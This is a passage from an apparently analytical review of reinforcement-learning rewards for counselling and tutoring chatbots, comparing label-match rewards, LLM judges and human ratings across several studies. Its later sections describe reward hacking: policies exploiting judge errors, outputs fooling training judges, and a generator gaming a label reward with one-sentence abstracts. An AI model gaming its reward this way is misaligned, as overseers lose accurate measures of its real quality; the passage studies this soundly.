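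The researchers then ran GRPO with 16 outputs per context. The table compares the models with reasoning before and after this stage. An exact match requires the same strategies in the same order as the reference.

| | All-in-One, before | All-in-One, after | One-by-One, before | One-by-One, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, all turns | 29.72% | 29.97% | 29.55% | 33.53% |
| Exact match, one strategy | 35.17% | 34.42% | 35.46% | 38.24% |
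| Exact match, several strategies | 6.35% | 10.88% | 4.24% | 13.36% |
| Word overlap with human reply (ROUGE-L) | 20.10 | 20.71 | 20.23 | 20.38 |
| Success with a simulated seeker | 32.31% | 34.62% | 26.15% | 40.00% |

The All-in-One method got about six more of the 2,389 test turns right overall. It gained roughly 20 among turns with several strategies and lost roughly 15 among the rest. The researchers had removed many single-strategy examples from its reinforcement-learning data to balance the rewards, which may explain both changes. One-by-One improved on both kinds of turn and got about 95 more right in total.

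Most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning. Adding the written reasoning raised exact match from 23.61% to 29.72% for All-in-One and from 24.99% to 29.55% for One-by-One. The all-or-nothing reward in *CARE* also raised strategy accuracy modestly, from 28.64% to 30.29%.

Even the best of these models chooses the reference strategy only one time in three. Many turns have more than one acceptable strategy, so the reward often penalises a reasonable choice.

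#### Conversations with a simulated seeker

In the whole-conversation test, GPT-5 played the person seeking support and judged after each turn whether that person felt worse, the same or better, or whether the issue was solved. The researchers averaged ten such judgements and counted the conversation as a success if the score passed a threshold within ten turns. The seekers' situations came from the 130 test conversations. All-in-One's gain was three conversations, which could easily be due to chance, while One-by-One's gain of 18 is less likely to be.

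However, the success measure is oddly strict. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model all had a success rate of zero when they played the supporter. One conversation with DeepSeek-R1 counted as a failure even though the seeker worked out how to stay neutral between two quarrelling friends, got both to agree to talk, and reported feeling relieved. The measure may reflect how quickly a supporter leads GPT-5 to declare the issue closed rather than how good the support is.

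Three annotators also ranked conversations from three systems in 50 cases, again with GPT-5 as the seeker. The average overall rank, where 1 is best, was 1.66 for All-in-One, 2.00 for One-by-One and 2.34 for a single-strategy baseline. But the baseline had neither written reasoning nor reinforcement learning and could use only one strategy per turn, so we can't tell from the rankings how much the reward contributed. The annotators ranked All-in-One ahead of One-by-One on average, although One-by-One was better at matching labels and had more success with the simulated seeker.

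### When another model writes the reply

*MIThinker* separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. Before each of the counsellor's turns in motivational interviewing, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters writes a "thought". In it, the model assesses the client's belief, desire, intention, emotion and trust, and picks a strategy such as "open question" or "complex reflection". GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B then uses the thought to write the reply. The small model never writes a reply during training, so the reward isn't based on replies.

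Counsellors don't record their thoughts, so the researchers gave a large model each counsellor's reply and its strategy label, and had it write thoughts that could have led to them. They kept a thought if it helped GPT-4o write a reply closer in meaning to the counsellor's than the one it wrote without the thought, and revised the others up to five times. The resulting 31,444 "oracle" thoughts, for 2,322 replies, served as training text and as the reference for the reward.

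The reward for a thought $T$ with an oracle thought $\hat{T}$ is the sum of three scores:

- The format score is 1 if the thought has all the required parts and 0 otherwise.
- The alignment score is the share of six labels that match the oracle thought:

$$R_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{6}\Big[\mathbb{1}(\text{strategy matches}) + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbb{1}(\text{client-state label } i \text{ matches})\Big].$$

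- The reasonableness score comes from a general reward model trained on human preferences, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The strategy therefore accounts for at most one-sixth of a point out of three. Suppose a thought has the right format, four correct client-state labels and a reasonableness score of 0.7. Its reward is 2.53 with the right strategy and 2.37 with the wrong one. A slightly more polished explanation could make up the difference, so it would be a mistake to credit everything the model learned to the strategy label. In addition, most of the client-state labels are a language model's guesses about what the client was thinking.

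The researchers tested the full system in simulated sessions and had a classifier code the counsellor's replies. The table shows the results with Llama-3-70B writing the replies, next to high-quality human sessions from AnnoMI. (These are demonstrations of motivational interviewing, so even the human benchmark isn't ordinary clinical practice.)

| | SFT | SFT and reinforcement learning | Human sessions |
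|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| Open questions, as a share of questions | 87.8% | 74.8% | 52.1% |
| Complex reflections, as a share of reflections | 75.7% | 66.6% | 51.4% |
| Responses consistent with the method | 87.1% | 88.5% | 82.4% |
| Counsellor's share of the talking | 41.8% | 45.2% | 53.4% |

Reinforcement learning moved four of the five figures closer to the human ones, and the pattern was the same with GPT-4o. It seems that SFT had left the model overusing open questions and complex reflections, and that matching human labels corrected some of the excess. Guidelines for motivational interviewing generally treat more of both as better, so by that standard the model got worse on two measures.

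These figures are based on what the replies did, so they are more informative than the accuracy of the strategy names. But the classifier was only a little over 70% accurate on its test data, and the figures cover whole sessions, so they don't reflect timing. GPT-4o's ratings of the sessions barely changed with reinforcement learning. The largest gain was 0.11 on a five-point scale, for partnership with the client, and all of the trained system's ratings stayed well below those of the human sessions.

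Counselling experts assessed the thoughts in 60 contexts. They judged between 72% and 81% of the trained model's client-state assessments accurate, depending on the type, compared with 71% to 79% for the oracle thoughts. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the model's reasons for choosing a strategy 0.65 on average and the oracle's 0.70. The differences were not statistically significant, even though the trained model was small and, unlike the oracle, had no access to the counsellor's reply.

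The experts also rated complete sessions and found the system about as good as CAMI, a much slower counselling agent made of several modules, and better than a system that only prompts a model to choose a strategy first. *MIThinker* suggests that reinforcement learning refined the model's reading of clients. The expert evaluations can't confirm this because they didn't include the version trained only with SFT.

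### Strategy choice on a different corpus

A model might improve on ESConv because it has learned the habits of ESConv's supporters. One way to check is to test it on another corpus. In *MIRAMIND*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Mindora, an 8-billion-parameter model, on several mental-health tasks. In one, it reads a summary of a client's case, writes some reasoning and selects from 13 counselling strategies, but doesn't write a reply. The training cases for this task came from PsyDTCorpus, which is partly synthetic, and the 133 test cases came from AnnoMI.

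The reward depended on agreement with the reference labels and on checks of format, length and the consistency of the reasoning. The score for strategy choice is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels shared by the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number of distinct labels across the two. Naming "questioning" and "encouragement" when the reference is "questioning" and "summarizing" scores 1/3. The table also shows the same models' average accuracy on psychiatry questions, which they learned to answer alongside strategy choice.

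| | Strategy choice | Psychiatry questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.149 | 0.617 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.146 | 0.767 |
| SFT only | 0.419 | 0.725 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 0.380 | 0.766 |
| Full Mindora | 0.402 | 0.772 |

The reinforcement learning clearly worked for psychiatry questions, which mostly have one right answer. For strategies, it brought no improvement on its own, and adding it after SFT lowered the score slightly, from 0.419 to 0.380, though this drop may be noise in such a small test set. There is no sign here that rewarding the right label taught the model anything about choosing strategies that it could apply to new sessions.

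Supervised fine-tuning nearly tripled the score. Some of that gain could be better judgement about clients, but the model probably also learned labelling conventions, such as how many strategies to list. None of the large general-purpose models in the comparison scored above 0.336, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.202. It seems unlikely that an 8-billion-parameter model understands counselling twice as well as these larger models. A model that lists every sensible strategy would score badly on this measure. The same research team also prepared the training and test labels in the same way.

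### Near-perfect labels and weak replies

The widest gap between labels and replies is in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (Zhang and Ive, 2025). Zhang and Ive trained GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, on therapy scenes from the television series *In Treatment*. The model writes the therapist's reply and then one of seven labels for the therapist's emotion. These labels describe tone, not strategy, but the reward works the same way, by comparing the model's label with the annotated one.

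| | GPT-2 | SFT | SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the emotion label | 66.96% | 92.29% | 99.34% |
| Word overlap with the human reply (ROUGE-L) | 4.1 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Average score from GPT-4o-mini, out of 5 | 1.06 | 1.66 | 1.72 |

The paper also gives 95.37% for the SFT model's label accuracy. After reinforcement learning, the labels were almost always right, but the replies were still poor. For example, when a user can't stop thinking about a grandmother who has died, the model answers, "And you wanna tell me what you wanna do for her?" and labels the reply "neutral".

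All three sample replies in the paper carry that label. The therapists in the series are mostly neutral, and Zhang and Ive acknowledge that the model overfitted to neutral responses. They also see some professional restraint in this, since a therapist who mirrors a client's distress may make it worse. That might justify the label, but it doesn't improve the reply to the grieving user. GPT-2 got two-thirds of the labels right even before fine-tuning, so high accuracy on this task evidently requires little understanding of emotion.

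The label reward may not be the only reason the replies were bad. Zhang and Ive also rewarded fluency, relevance, empathy and positive sentiment, using other programs to measure each from the reply. GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters and may be incapable of much better. The experiment does show that label accuracy can approach 100% while the replies stay bad.

### Do the replies carry out the named strategy?

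There is some reason to expect the model's replies to match the strategies it names. SFT trains it on thousands of replies that follow their labels, and Zhu and colleagues' KL penalty, though weak, discourages it from drifting away from that behaviour. But the reward does nothing to keep replies consistent with their labels. Neither *CARE* nor the later study by Zhu and colleagues reports how often the two match.

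Word overlap can't show what the model learned. When Liu and colleagues gave their chatbot the gold strategy instead of a predicted one, ROUGE-L rose by 2.44 points. If the chatbot's predictions were right a third of the time, this would imply a gain of about 0.15 for every four-point rise in strategy accuracy. One-by-One gained four points of accuracy and 0.15 of ROUGE-L, which matches this estimate. But All-in-One gained 0.61 of ROUGE-L with almost no change in accuracy, so differences of this size can have other causes.

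Reading individual replies can also mislead. In an example from *CARE*, a person who has lost a job feels like an outcast. The model's reply repeats the human reference almost word for word, including the slip "would have spoke up". *CARE* criticises the reference for downplaying the person's worry but praises the model's reply for challenging a distorted belief. It also credits the model with the sentence "I do not think that is true", which isn't in the printed reply. The example may therefore contain a mistake and, as printed, is poor evidence that the reply follows the plan.

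*MIThinker* comes closer to a proper test. When its system was given the start of a human session, the strategy in its next reply matched the human counsellor's 43.33% of the time. A mismatch could mean either that the small model chose a different strategy from the counsellor or that the large model failed to carry out the one it was given, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

Better evidence would be easy to collect. Annotators could label the replies without seeing the strategy names, and researchers could count how often the labels match the names. Researchers could also replace "hint" with "correct response" before the model writes its reply and see whether the reply changes. *Move by Move* (2026) notes that research on strategy-guided dialogue has evaluated therapist-like behaviour mainly with word overlap and LLM judges, not with annotations by expert clinicians.

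Another option is to change the reward. *FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the score for the strategy by a score for the reply, because a reply can fail even when the reasoning before it looks plausible. A well-chosen strategy therefore gets no reward if the reply scores zero.

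## What does a model learn when its reply is judged against the label?

The model learns to write replies that do something different, such as leaving the learner to find the mistake. In the best-tested experiment, ratings from people who didn't know which conversations came from the trained model showed about as much improvement as scores from the judge that supplied the reward. It is less clear how much of this learning comes from the labels, because a reward that scores replies usually covers many other qualities.

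A classifier or an LLM judge reads the finished reply and scores how well it carries out the strategy in the gold label. If the label is "hint", then "Look at your verb: when did this happen?" should score well, and "Yesterday I went to the cinema", which gives the answer, should score badly. The model doesn't have to name a strategy, so it can't get any reward by announcing a hint and then giving the answer.

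The training arithmetic changes too. Under a label-match reward, every reply that follows a given name has the same advantage, so the average push on the wording is zero. When the advantage $A(y)$ depends on the reply itself, the average push is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[A(y)\,\nabla \log P(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_{y} A(y)\,\nabla P(y \mid x),$$

and this sum doesn't generally cancel. Training moves probability from replies with negative advantages to replies with positive ones, so the reward can teach a model to write a better hint. The drawback is that the score now comes from another model, whose mistakes the policy can learn to exploit.

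### Early rewards from classifiers

Srivastava, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Response-act Guided Reinforced Dialogue Generation for Mental Health Counseling*, built READER, a version of GPT-2 that predicts what the next utterance should do and then writes it. They trained it with PPO on 149 counselling sessions in which every utterance has one of 12 labels, such as "information request" or "acknowledgment". The reward was

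$$r = \lambda_1\,\text{ROUGE} + \lambda_2\,\text{BERTScore} + \lambda_3\,\rho - \lambda_4\,\text{RE}.$$

ROUGE measures how closely the reply's wording matches the output of a reference model, the pre-trained GPT-2, and BERTScore measures how closely its meaning matches. The term $\rho$ comes from a classifier of the 12 labels, and RE (relative entropy) works like a KL penalty.

Three of the four terms therefore keep READER close to the reference model. Only the label term concerns what the reply is supposed to do. At one point, the paper describes this term as the classifier's highest score for any label, which would reward a reply for being easy to classify, whether or not it matched the intended label.

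The gains were small. When replies were compared with the human ones, removing the part of the model that predicts labels lowered ROUGE-L from 16.32 to 15.90. Ten raters scored 50 replies and gave READER 2.95 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 2.44 for GPT-2 with ordinary fine-tuning. Neither test measures whether a reply that was supposed to request information did so.

In the same year, Mishra, Priya and Ekbal's *Help Me Heal* used a reward that compares strategies more directly. Their system counsels victims of crime. A classifier assigns each generated reply to one of 11 classes, such as "emotional support" or "legal awareness", and the reward compares the result with the human reply. This comparison has a weight of 0.3, and the rest of the reward covers politeness, empathy, coherence and avoiding repetition.

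However, the printed formula can't be quite right. It subtracts the classifier's probabilities for the generated reply, summed over all strategies. That sum is always 1, so the strategy reward would be the same for every reply. The sum was probably meant to leave out the correct strategy.

The share of replies that used a counselling strategy rose from 77.13% with no reward to 80.30% with all five rewards, but this measure counts any strategy, including a wrong one. Six evaluators who chatted with the systems rated their counselling strategies 3.39 and 3.94 out of 5. The scale ran from "non-counseling" to "highly counseling", so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean the strategy suited the moment.

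In *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to always answer a client with a reflection, so it never had to choose a strategy. A classifier scored how good a reflection each reply was, and other programs scored its fluency and coherence. The researchers mainly wanted to know how to weight the three scores. Their method, DynaOpt, adjusts the weights during training based on which earlier adjustments improved the scores on held-out data.

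DynaOpt raised the classifier's reflection score by 7.80% over SFT, and equal weights raised it by 4.48%. Two experts in motivational interviewing then graded a sample of 100 replies as non-reflections, simple reflections or complex reflections. On a scale from 0 to 100, the experts' grades averaged 32.1 for DynaOpt and 28.3 for equal weights, while the classifier's scores for the same two models were 73.5 and 69.4.

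The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a simple reflection counts as 50 on the experts' scale, and even DynaOpt's average reply scored below that. To a teenager whose parents refused to arrange family therapy, it wrote, "You're questioning whether or not you can get help for your entire family." This has the form of a reflection but misses the teenager's frustration with the parents. The experts and the classifier both scored DynaOpt above equal weights. The experts didn't grade the SFT model, so their ratings can't show that reinforcement learning improved on it.

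### An English tutor trained against hidden labels

Yang and colleagues gave the judge a much bigger role. Their TACTutor is a version of Qwen3.5-4B, and they trained it with GRPO on eight replies to each context. The policy sees the conversation, the learner's level and the difficulty of the task. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also sees the gold labels, their definitions and the human tutor's reply. It marks each reply from 1 to 5 on five scales:

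- **Move:** whether the reply does what the gold label calls for and the conversation needs.
- **Agency:** whether it helps without doing the learner's work.
- **English:** whether its corrections, explanations and examples are accurate.
- **Tone:** whether it sounds natural and supportive.
- **Concision:** whether it stays focused and short enough to take in.

The judge also answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the reply is acceptable ($a$), whether it gives away the answer or helps too much ($l$), and whether it is off-task or incoherent ($o$). With $q_d$ for the mark on scale $d$, the reward is

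$$r = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{d}\frac{q_d - 1}{4} + 0.2\,r_{\text{ground}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{strategy}} + 0.2\,a - l - o.$$

The grounding term rewards cues that fit the intended purpose, and the format term penalises malformed replies. The strategy term rewards behaviour specific to a strategy, such as clearly signalling an error or briefly confirming an answer. There is also a separate KL penalty.

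The average of the five marks lies between 0 and 1, and the yes-or-no answers contribute between −2 and 0.2. The paper doesn't state the range of the other three terms. If each ran from −1 to 1, the total would lie between −2.6 and 1.8 and never reach the researchers' limits of −3 and 2 on the reward.

This example uses the cinema sentence, with "hint" as the gold label. The marks in the table are invented, and the rewards omit the three terms that have no stated range.

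| Reply | Move | Agency | English | Tone | Concision | Answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Look at your verb: when did this happen?" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Acceptable | 0.95 + 0.2 = 1.15 |
| "'Go' isn't right here." | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Acceptable | 0.85 + 0.2 = 1.05 |
| "Yesterday I went to the cinema." | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Gives the answer | 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 |

Flagging the error instead of hinting at it lowers the model's reward by 0.10, while giving the answer lowers it by 1.55. Going from the worst to the best move on the move scale adds only 0.2. The reward therefore discourages giving answers away much more strongly than it encourages any particular alternative, although the strategy term may widen the gap between a hint and an error flag.

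GRPO's scaling within each group can change this balance. Suppose the policy samples two hints, one error flag and one correction. The advantages are about +0.63, +0.63, +0.47 and −1.73, so training reinforces the error flag nearly as strongly as the hints. Later, when the model has stopped correcting, a group might contain two hints and two error flags. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the whole update depends on the choice between a hint and an error flag.

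The paper includes some of the judge's marks for replies the model wrote before training. In one lesson, a student asked whether an exercise needed only phrasal verbs with "set". The human tutor said yes, but the model said "Not quite!" and listed other verbs. The judge gave the model's reply the lowest mark on all five scales, including tone. In another lesson, the human tutor agreed with a student's remark in two short sentences. The model wrote four sentences, including an invitation to rewrite an introduction, and got full marks on every scale, including concision.

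The second case shows that a reply can differ widely from the recorded one and still earn the full reward, which is what the researchers wanted. But the five scales don't look very independent. A judge that rates a reply's main move highly may also give it higher scores for everything else.

### What improved, and why

Yang and colleagues tested TACTutor on 78 new contexts, chosen to balance the strategies. The table shows the judge's scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, and the share of replies that gave away the answer or helped too much.

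| | Move | Agency | English | Tone | Concision | Overall | Gave too much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.798 | 0.756 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 34.6% |
| TACTutor | 0.692 | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.832 | 2.6% |
| qwen3.7-max | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.962 | 0.926 | 0.766 | 0.829 | 9.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.756 | 0.708 | 0.949 | 0.939 | 0.734 | 0.817 | 12.8% |
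| GPT-5.5 | 0.724 | 0.619 | 0.974 | 0.843 | 0.712 | 0.774 | 26.9% |

The biggest change is that the model gave away answers in two contexts, down from 27. The reward penalised this behaviour most heavily. Agency and concision account for about 60% of the overall gain, and the move scale for about 17%. Some of the gain in concision may come from a 96-token limit on replies during training.

On the move scale, which comes closest to measuring the choice of strategy, TACTutor scores below five larger models. Its overall lead over qwen3.7-max is tiny compared with the 95% confidence interval for its own score (0.785 to 0.874). Still, this is a good result for a model with 4 billion parameters, and TACTutor's choice of moves improved substantially.

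A tutor can also avoid giving answers away by withholding them even from learners who need them. Doing so should lower its move score where the gold label is "correct response". The paper doesn't break the scores down by strategy, so we can't tell whether TACTutor learned when to correct learners or mostly learned to withhold answers.

#### Does the label make the difference?

The experiment can't answer this. No version of the training removes the gold label or the strategy term while keeping everything else the same.

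The paper reports a score of 0.663 for the model after SFT alone, barely above the untrained model's 0.629, so nearly all of the gain came with GRPO. But this comparison is weak because the SFT stage was extremely light. It lasted 37 steps and used about 150 of the 2,702 training examples, with a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-8}$. GRPO ran for up to 10,000 steps with a learning rate about 60 times as high. The model had hardly begun to imitate the human tutors during SFT, so we don't know what ordinary SFT on the whole dataset would have achieved.

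Because the SFT was light, the reference model was still close to the original Qwen. The KL penalty therefore mostly kept TACTutor close to how a general-purpose chatbot talks, rather than to the tutors' habits.

A useful test would repeat the GRPO stage with a judge that uses the same five scales but sees neither the gold label nor the human reply. Hiding only the label might change little, since a judge can often work out the strategy from the human tutor's words. If the tutor trained with both hidden did just as well, the 13 labels would have contributed little beyond a general description of good teaching.

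Other researchers already use rewards that don't need a gold label for each turn. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, a judge with 14 billion parameters scores a whole conversation, giving one point for each of five qualities, such as stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. The judge in *PEARL* (2026) also scores whole conversations, using the problem, its solution and the student's changing state of understanding. Annotating thousands of turns with strategies is expensive, so it matters whether the labels add anything to rewards like these.

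#### What learners noticed

Fifty learners each held a short conversation with four anonymous tutors and rated them from 1 to 7. TACTutor averaged 5.54, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 5.47, GLM-5.2 5.45 and the untrained model 5.15.

These ratings don't depend on the judge, so they are valuable evidence that training made a difference people can notice. However, the paper reports no significance tests, and the pattern doesn't quite match the benchmark results. The largest gain over the untrained model was in encouragement (0.58 points), and the smallest was in support for correcting one's own mistakes (0.20). On self-correction, learners rated TACTutor slightly below both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, even though TACTutor gave away far fewer answers than either, according to the judge.

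This may be because learners don't notice when a tutor leaves them room to think, or don't count it as support. The conversations may also have contained few mistakes to correct. In any case, learners' ratings of a tutor don't measure how much they learned, which needs a separate test.

TACTutor also did better than its starting model on four other tutoring benchmarks. The largest gain was on MRBench, a test of mathematics tutoring, where its score rose from 0.743 to 0.880. This suggests that some of what it learned applies beyond English lessons. But the researchers partly considered the qualities these benchmarks measure when they designed the reward, so the tests aren't wholly independent of the training.

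### Testing with the judge used in training

DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied TACTutor's reward and then marked its benchmark replies, using the same five scales and the same kinds of hidden information. The benchmark contexts were new, so the result shows that the training carried over to unseen conversations, but not that other judges would agree with the marks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend reading the benchmark alongside other tests.

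The problem is easiest to see by splitting a judge's score $J$ into two parts:

$$J = Q + e,$$

where $Q$ is the quality the judge should measure and $e$ is its error. Training makes replies with a high $J$ more common, and $J$ can be high because the reply is good or because the judge overrates it. Suppose a judge slightly overrates any reply that ends with a question. The policy will learn to end with questions, and its score will rise even if its hints are no better. The same judge will then repeat the same error in the test.

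A judge can be accurate on ordinary replies and still have this problem. Its errors might average zero before training, but training favours replies the judge scores too high, so the average error becomes positive.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies with small judges based on Qwen3-1.7B, then scored the results with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. All of the policies eventually earned very high scores from their own judges. But when the small judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, the larger model's scores for the policy fell very low. Judges that reasoned first produced better policies, but these also got worse as training went on.

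A second LLM judge can expose this kind of failure, but it may share some of the first one's errors. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), replies that fooled two of the training judges also partly fooled Llama-3.2-3B, a judge from another model family, but replies that fooled a third training judge hardly fooled it. The paper also describes work by Zhou (2026) on school mathematics problems, in which a judge passed more and more of the policy's answers while the share of correct answers stayed flat. Judges from other families made the same errors.

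Human raters are a stronger check because their errors are less likely to match the judge's. If the policy has learned to exploit a quirk of one language model, raters who don't share that quirk will see little or no improvement. Human ratings can be noisy, but noise unrelated to the training doesn't systematically favour the trained model. The raters also need not to know which model wrote each reply, or they may favour the one they expect to be better.

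This check would take little work for TACTutor. Two experienced teachers could mark the 156 benchmark replies from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

### A therapist trained on whole conversations

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) did collect such ratings in *TherapyGym*. They trained Qwen3-4B to practise cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which the therapist helps a patient examine and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, with which supervisors assess therapists, instead of a gold label for each turn. The scale scores 11 skills from 0 to 6, including setting an agenda, asking for feedback, choosing a strategy for change and assigning homework.

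Another language model plays the patient, and the two exchange ten messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reads the whole conversation and scores it. The reward for a conversation $d$ is

$$R(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{9}\frac{\text{skill}_i(d)}{6} - 0.1 \times (\text{number of safety flags}).$$

The researchers left two of the 11 skills out of the reward because human raters agreed too little on them. The four safety flags cover giving medical advice and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious difficulty in daily functioning.

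As printed, the formula penalises safety failures very lightly. Failing to address a crisis would lower the reward by 0.1, which is less than losing a single point on one skill would (one-sixth, or 0.17). Elsewhere, however, the paper calls the reward a weighted average. If the nine skills are averaged rather than added, the same penalty equals a loss of 5.4 points on one skill. Averaging also fits better with the paper's report that a penalty of 0.2 often made the reward negative early in training.

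The rate of safety violations, as scored by the judge, fell from 0.38 to 0.13 with the penalty, whatever its exact size, but rose to 0.43 without it.

Scoring whole conversations suits skills such as following an agenda, which no single reply can show. It also makes the training signal coarser, because every word the therapist model writes in a conversation gets the same advantage. Missing a crisis in the eighth message therefore also lowers the advantage for a good question in the second. Judging is expensive too, as the researchers estimate that $576 of the main run's cost of about $700 went on having Claude read 17,920 conversations.

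#### Did human raters agree?

Two practitioners trained in CBT rated 20 conversations from before the model's training and 20 from after it, without knowing which were which. The judge scored the same conversations. All the figures in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Judge, before | Judge, after | Humans, before | Humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy for change | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
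| Focus on key thoughts and behaviour | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Agenda | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Homework | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Average of nine skills | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Rate of safety violations | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The average gain was 0.42 when scored by human raters and 0.43 when scored by the judge. These figures are much closer than expected if the policy had mainly learned to exploit the judge's errors. On an earlier set of conversations, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores was 0.56. If training had only picked out the kinds of conversation that the judge happened to score highly, the human gain would have been only a little over half as large as the judge's, assuming both sets of scores are about equally spread out.

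The safety figures are less reassuring. Before training, the judge and the human raters found the same overall rate of violations, but afterwards the humans found more than the judge did. On the earlier conversations, the judge had tended to flag too much. Experts confirmed 61 of its 129 flags, and it missed only ten violations. We would expect this shift from too strict to too lenient if the policy had learned to satisfy the judge without fully fixing the problem. But with only 20 conversations in each group, the gap could also be due to chance.

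The two practitioners were coauthors of the paper. They didn't know which model had written a conversation, but a trained therapist model that sets agendas and assigns homework may be easy to recognise. Huang and colleagues therefore asked an outside clinician to blindly rate ten conversations from each group. The average ratings were 0.189 before training and 0.689 after.

That is an even larger gain, but the reported standard deviation across the ten untrained conversations is strangely small. It is 0.012, while one extra point on one skill would change a conversation's average by 0.019. Either the clinician gave nearly all of those conversations the same total, or the figure is not a standard deviation.

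Scores from other language models all rose after training, but their levels differed. Huang and colleagues had three judges score another 60 conversations, half of them from before training. The average rose from 0.190 to 0.591 with Claude, from 0.436 to 0.763 with o3-mini, and from 0.311 to 0.790 with DeepSeek-R1. Because o3-mini's average for the untrained model was more than twice Claude's, a score such as 0.59 means little without a comparison.

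#### How far the skills carried over

The therapist model had trained with only one simulated patient model, so it might have learned what worked on that one specifically. Huang and colleagues tested it with two others. The average over all 11 skills rose from 0.193 to 0.585 with one and from 0.161 to 0.620 with the other.

The two skills left out of the reward improved as well. "Guided discovery", helping patients to reach their own conclusions, rose from 0.092 to 0.708 with the first of the new patients. According to the judge, then, the model had learned more than the nine skills it was rewarded for. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since Claude supplied the scores and the researchers had excluded the two skills because people couldn't agree on how to rate them. A judge that gives a conversation high scores for structure may also score it highly for guided discovery.

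In the sample conversations, the model mostly offered comfort before training. After training, it used more recognisable CBT techniques, such as saying "Let's separate fear from fact", and asked patients what they had been thinking at a particular moment.

However, some of the paper's comparisons are generous to the trained model. It cites the trained model's "Let's explore this together" as an example of respecting the patient's choices. It finds no such respect in the untrained model's "You don't have to talk to Ivan right now", although this seems to leave the patient more choice.

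The rating scale is also limited in what it can measure. Huang and colleagues had the judge score 133 real sessions from AnnoMI, and it separated the good sessions from the poor ones well, with averages of 0.41 and 0.13. The trained model averages about 0.6 on the same 11 skills, well above the good human sessions. But the human counsellors were practising motivational interviewing, which doesn't call for a CBT agenda or CBT homework, and they lose marks on the scale for leaving these out. Their lower scores therefore don't show that a model with 4 billion parameters is a better counsellor. A model trained on this reward learns to do what CBT supervisors look for. Since all of its patients were simulated, nobody yet knows whether that would help a real one.

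## How do models earn label rewards without the intended behaviour?

Models earn these rewards by producing the features that the scorer checks for and leaving out the rest of the intended behaviour. The label "hint", for example, describes something a tutor does, but a scorer can detect only some signs of it in the text. Suppose the scorer checks that a reply asks a question, mentions the verb and doesn't give the corrected sentence. If a learner writes "Yesterday I go to the cinema", the reply "Verb?" passes all three checks, although few beginners would know what to do with it.

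Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, use a definition from theoretical work by Skalse and colleagues. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average measured reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_Q(\pi)$ the average true quality of what it writes. The reward is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_Q(\pi') < J_Q(\pi).$$

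Skalse and colleagues found that, apart from trivial cases, every stand-in for the true reward is hackable in this sense. The practical question is whether training finds the bad policy. The clearest cases where it does come from tasks close to counselling and tutoring, with rewards that work in much the same way.

### Meeting every label in one sentence

Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *ACTG-ARL*, wanted synthetic biomedical text that would not expose private records. Their generator, a Gemma model with a billion parameters, writes a scientific abstract to match eight requested labels, such as the research area, the organism and the goal of the study. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reads the abstract and assigns its own eight labels. The reward is the share that agree:

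$$r = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\mathbb{1}(\text{requested label}_k = \text{detected label}_k).$$

The generator matched 53% of the labels before reinforcement learning. Training with PPO raised this share, but the generated abstracts shrank to single sentences, while real abstracts in the dataset average about 300 tokens. One of these sentences scored 8 out of 8 for saying that the study had "experimentally evaluated whether larval synaptic plasticity is preserved by modulating spatial memory formation" in fruit flies.

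The words "synaptic plasticity" matched the labels for both research area (neuroscience) and scale (cellular). The name of the fly matched the organism label and implied a study with animal replicates. "Experimentally evaluated" counted as laboratory work, memory formation as behavioural data, and the clause beginning with "whether" as investigating a mechanism. The last label, "no specific disease mentioned", applies to any text that doesn't mention a disease. The sentence gives no results because none of the labels required them.

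Hu and colleagues noticed the problem because they also tracked MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of real ones. The reward rose, which on its own would have looked like success, but MAUVE fell sharply, and the reason was clear from the outputs.

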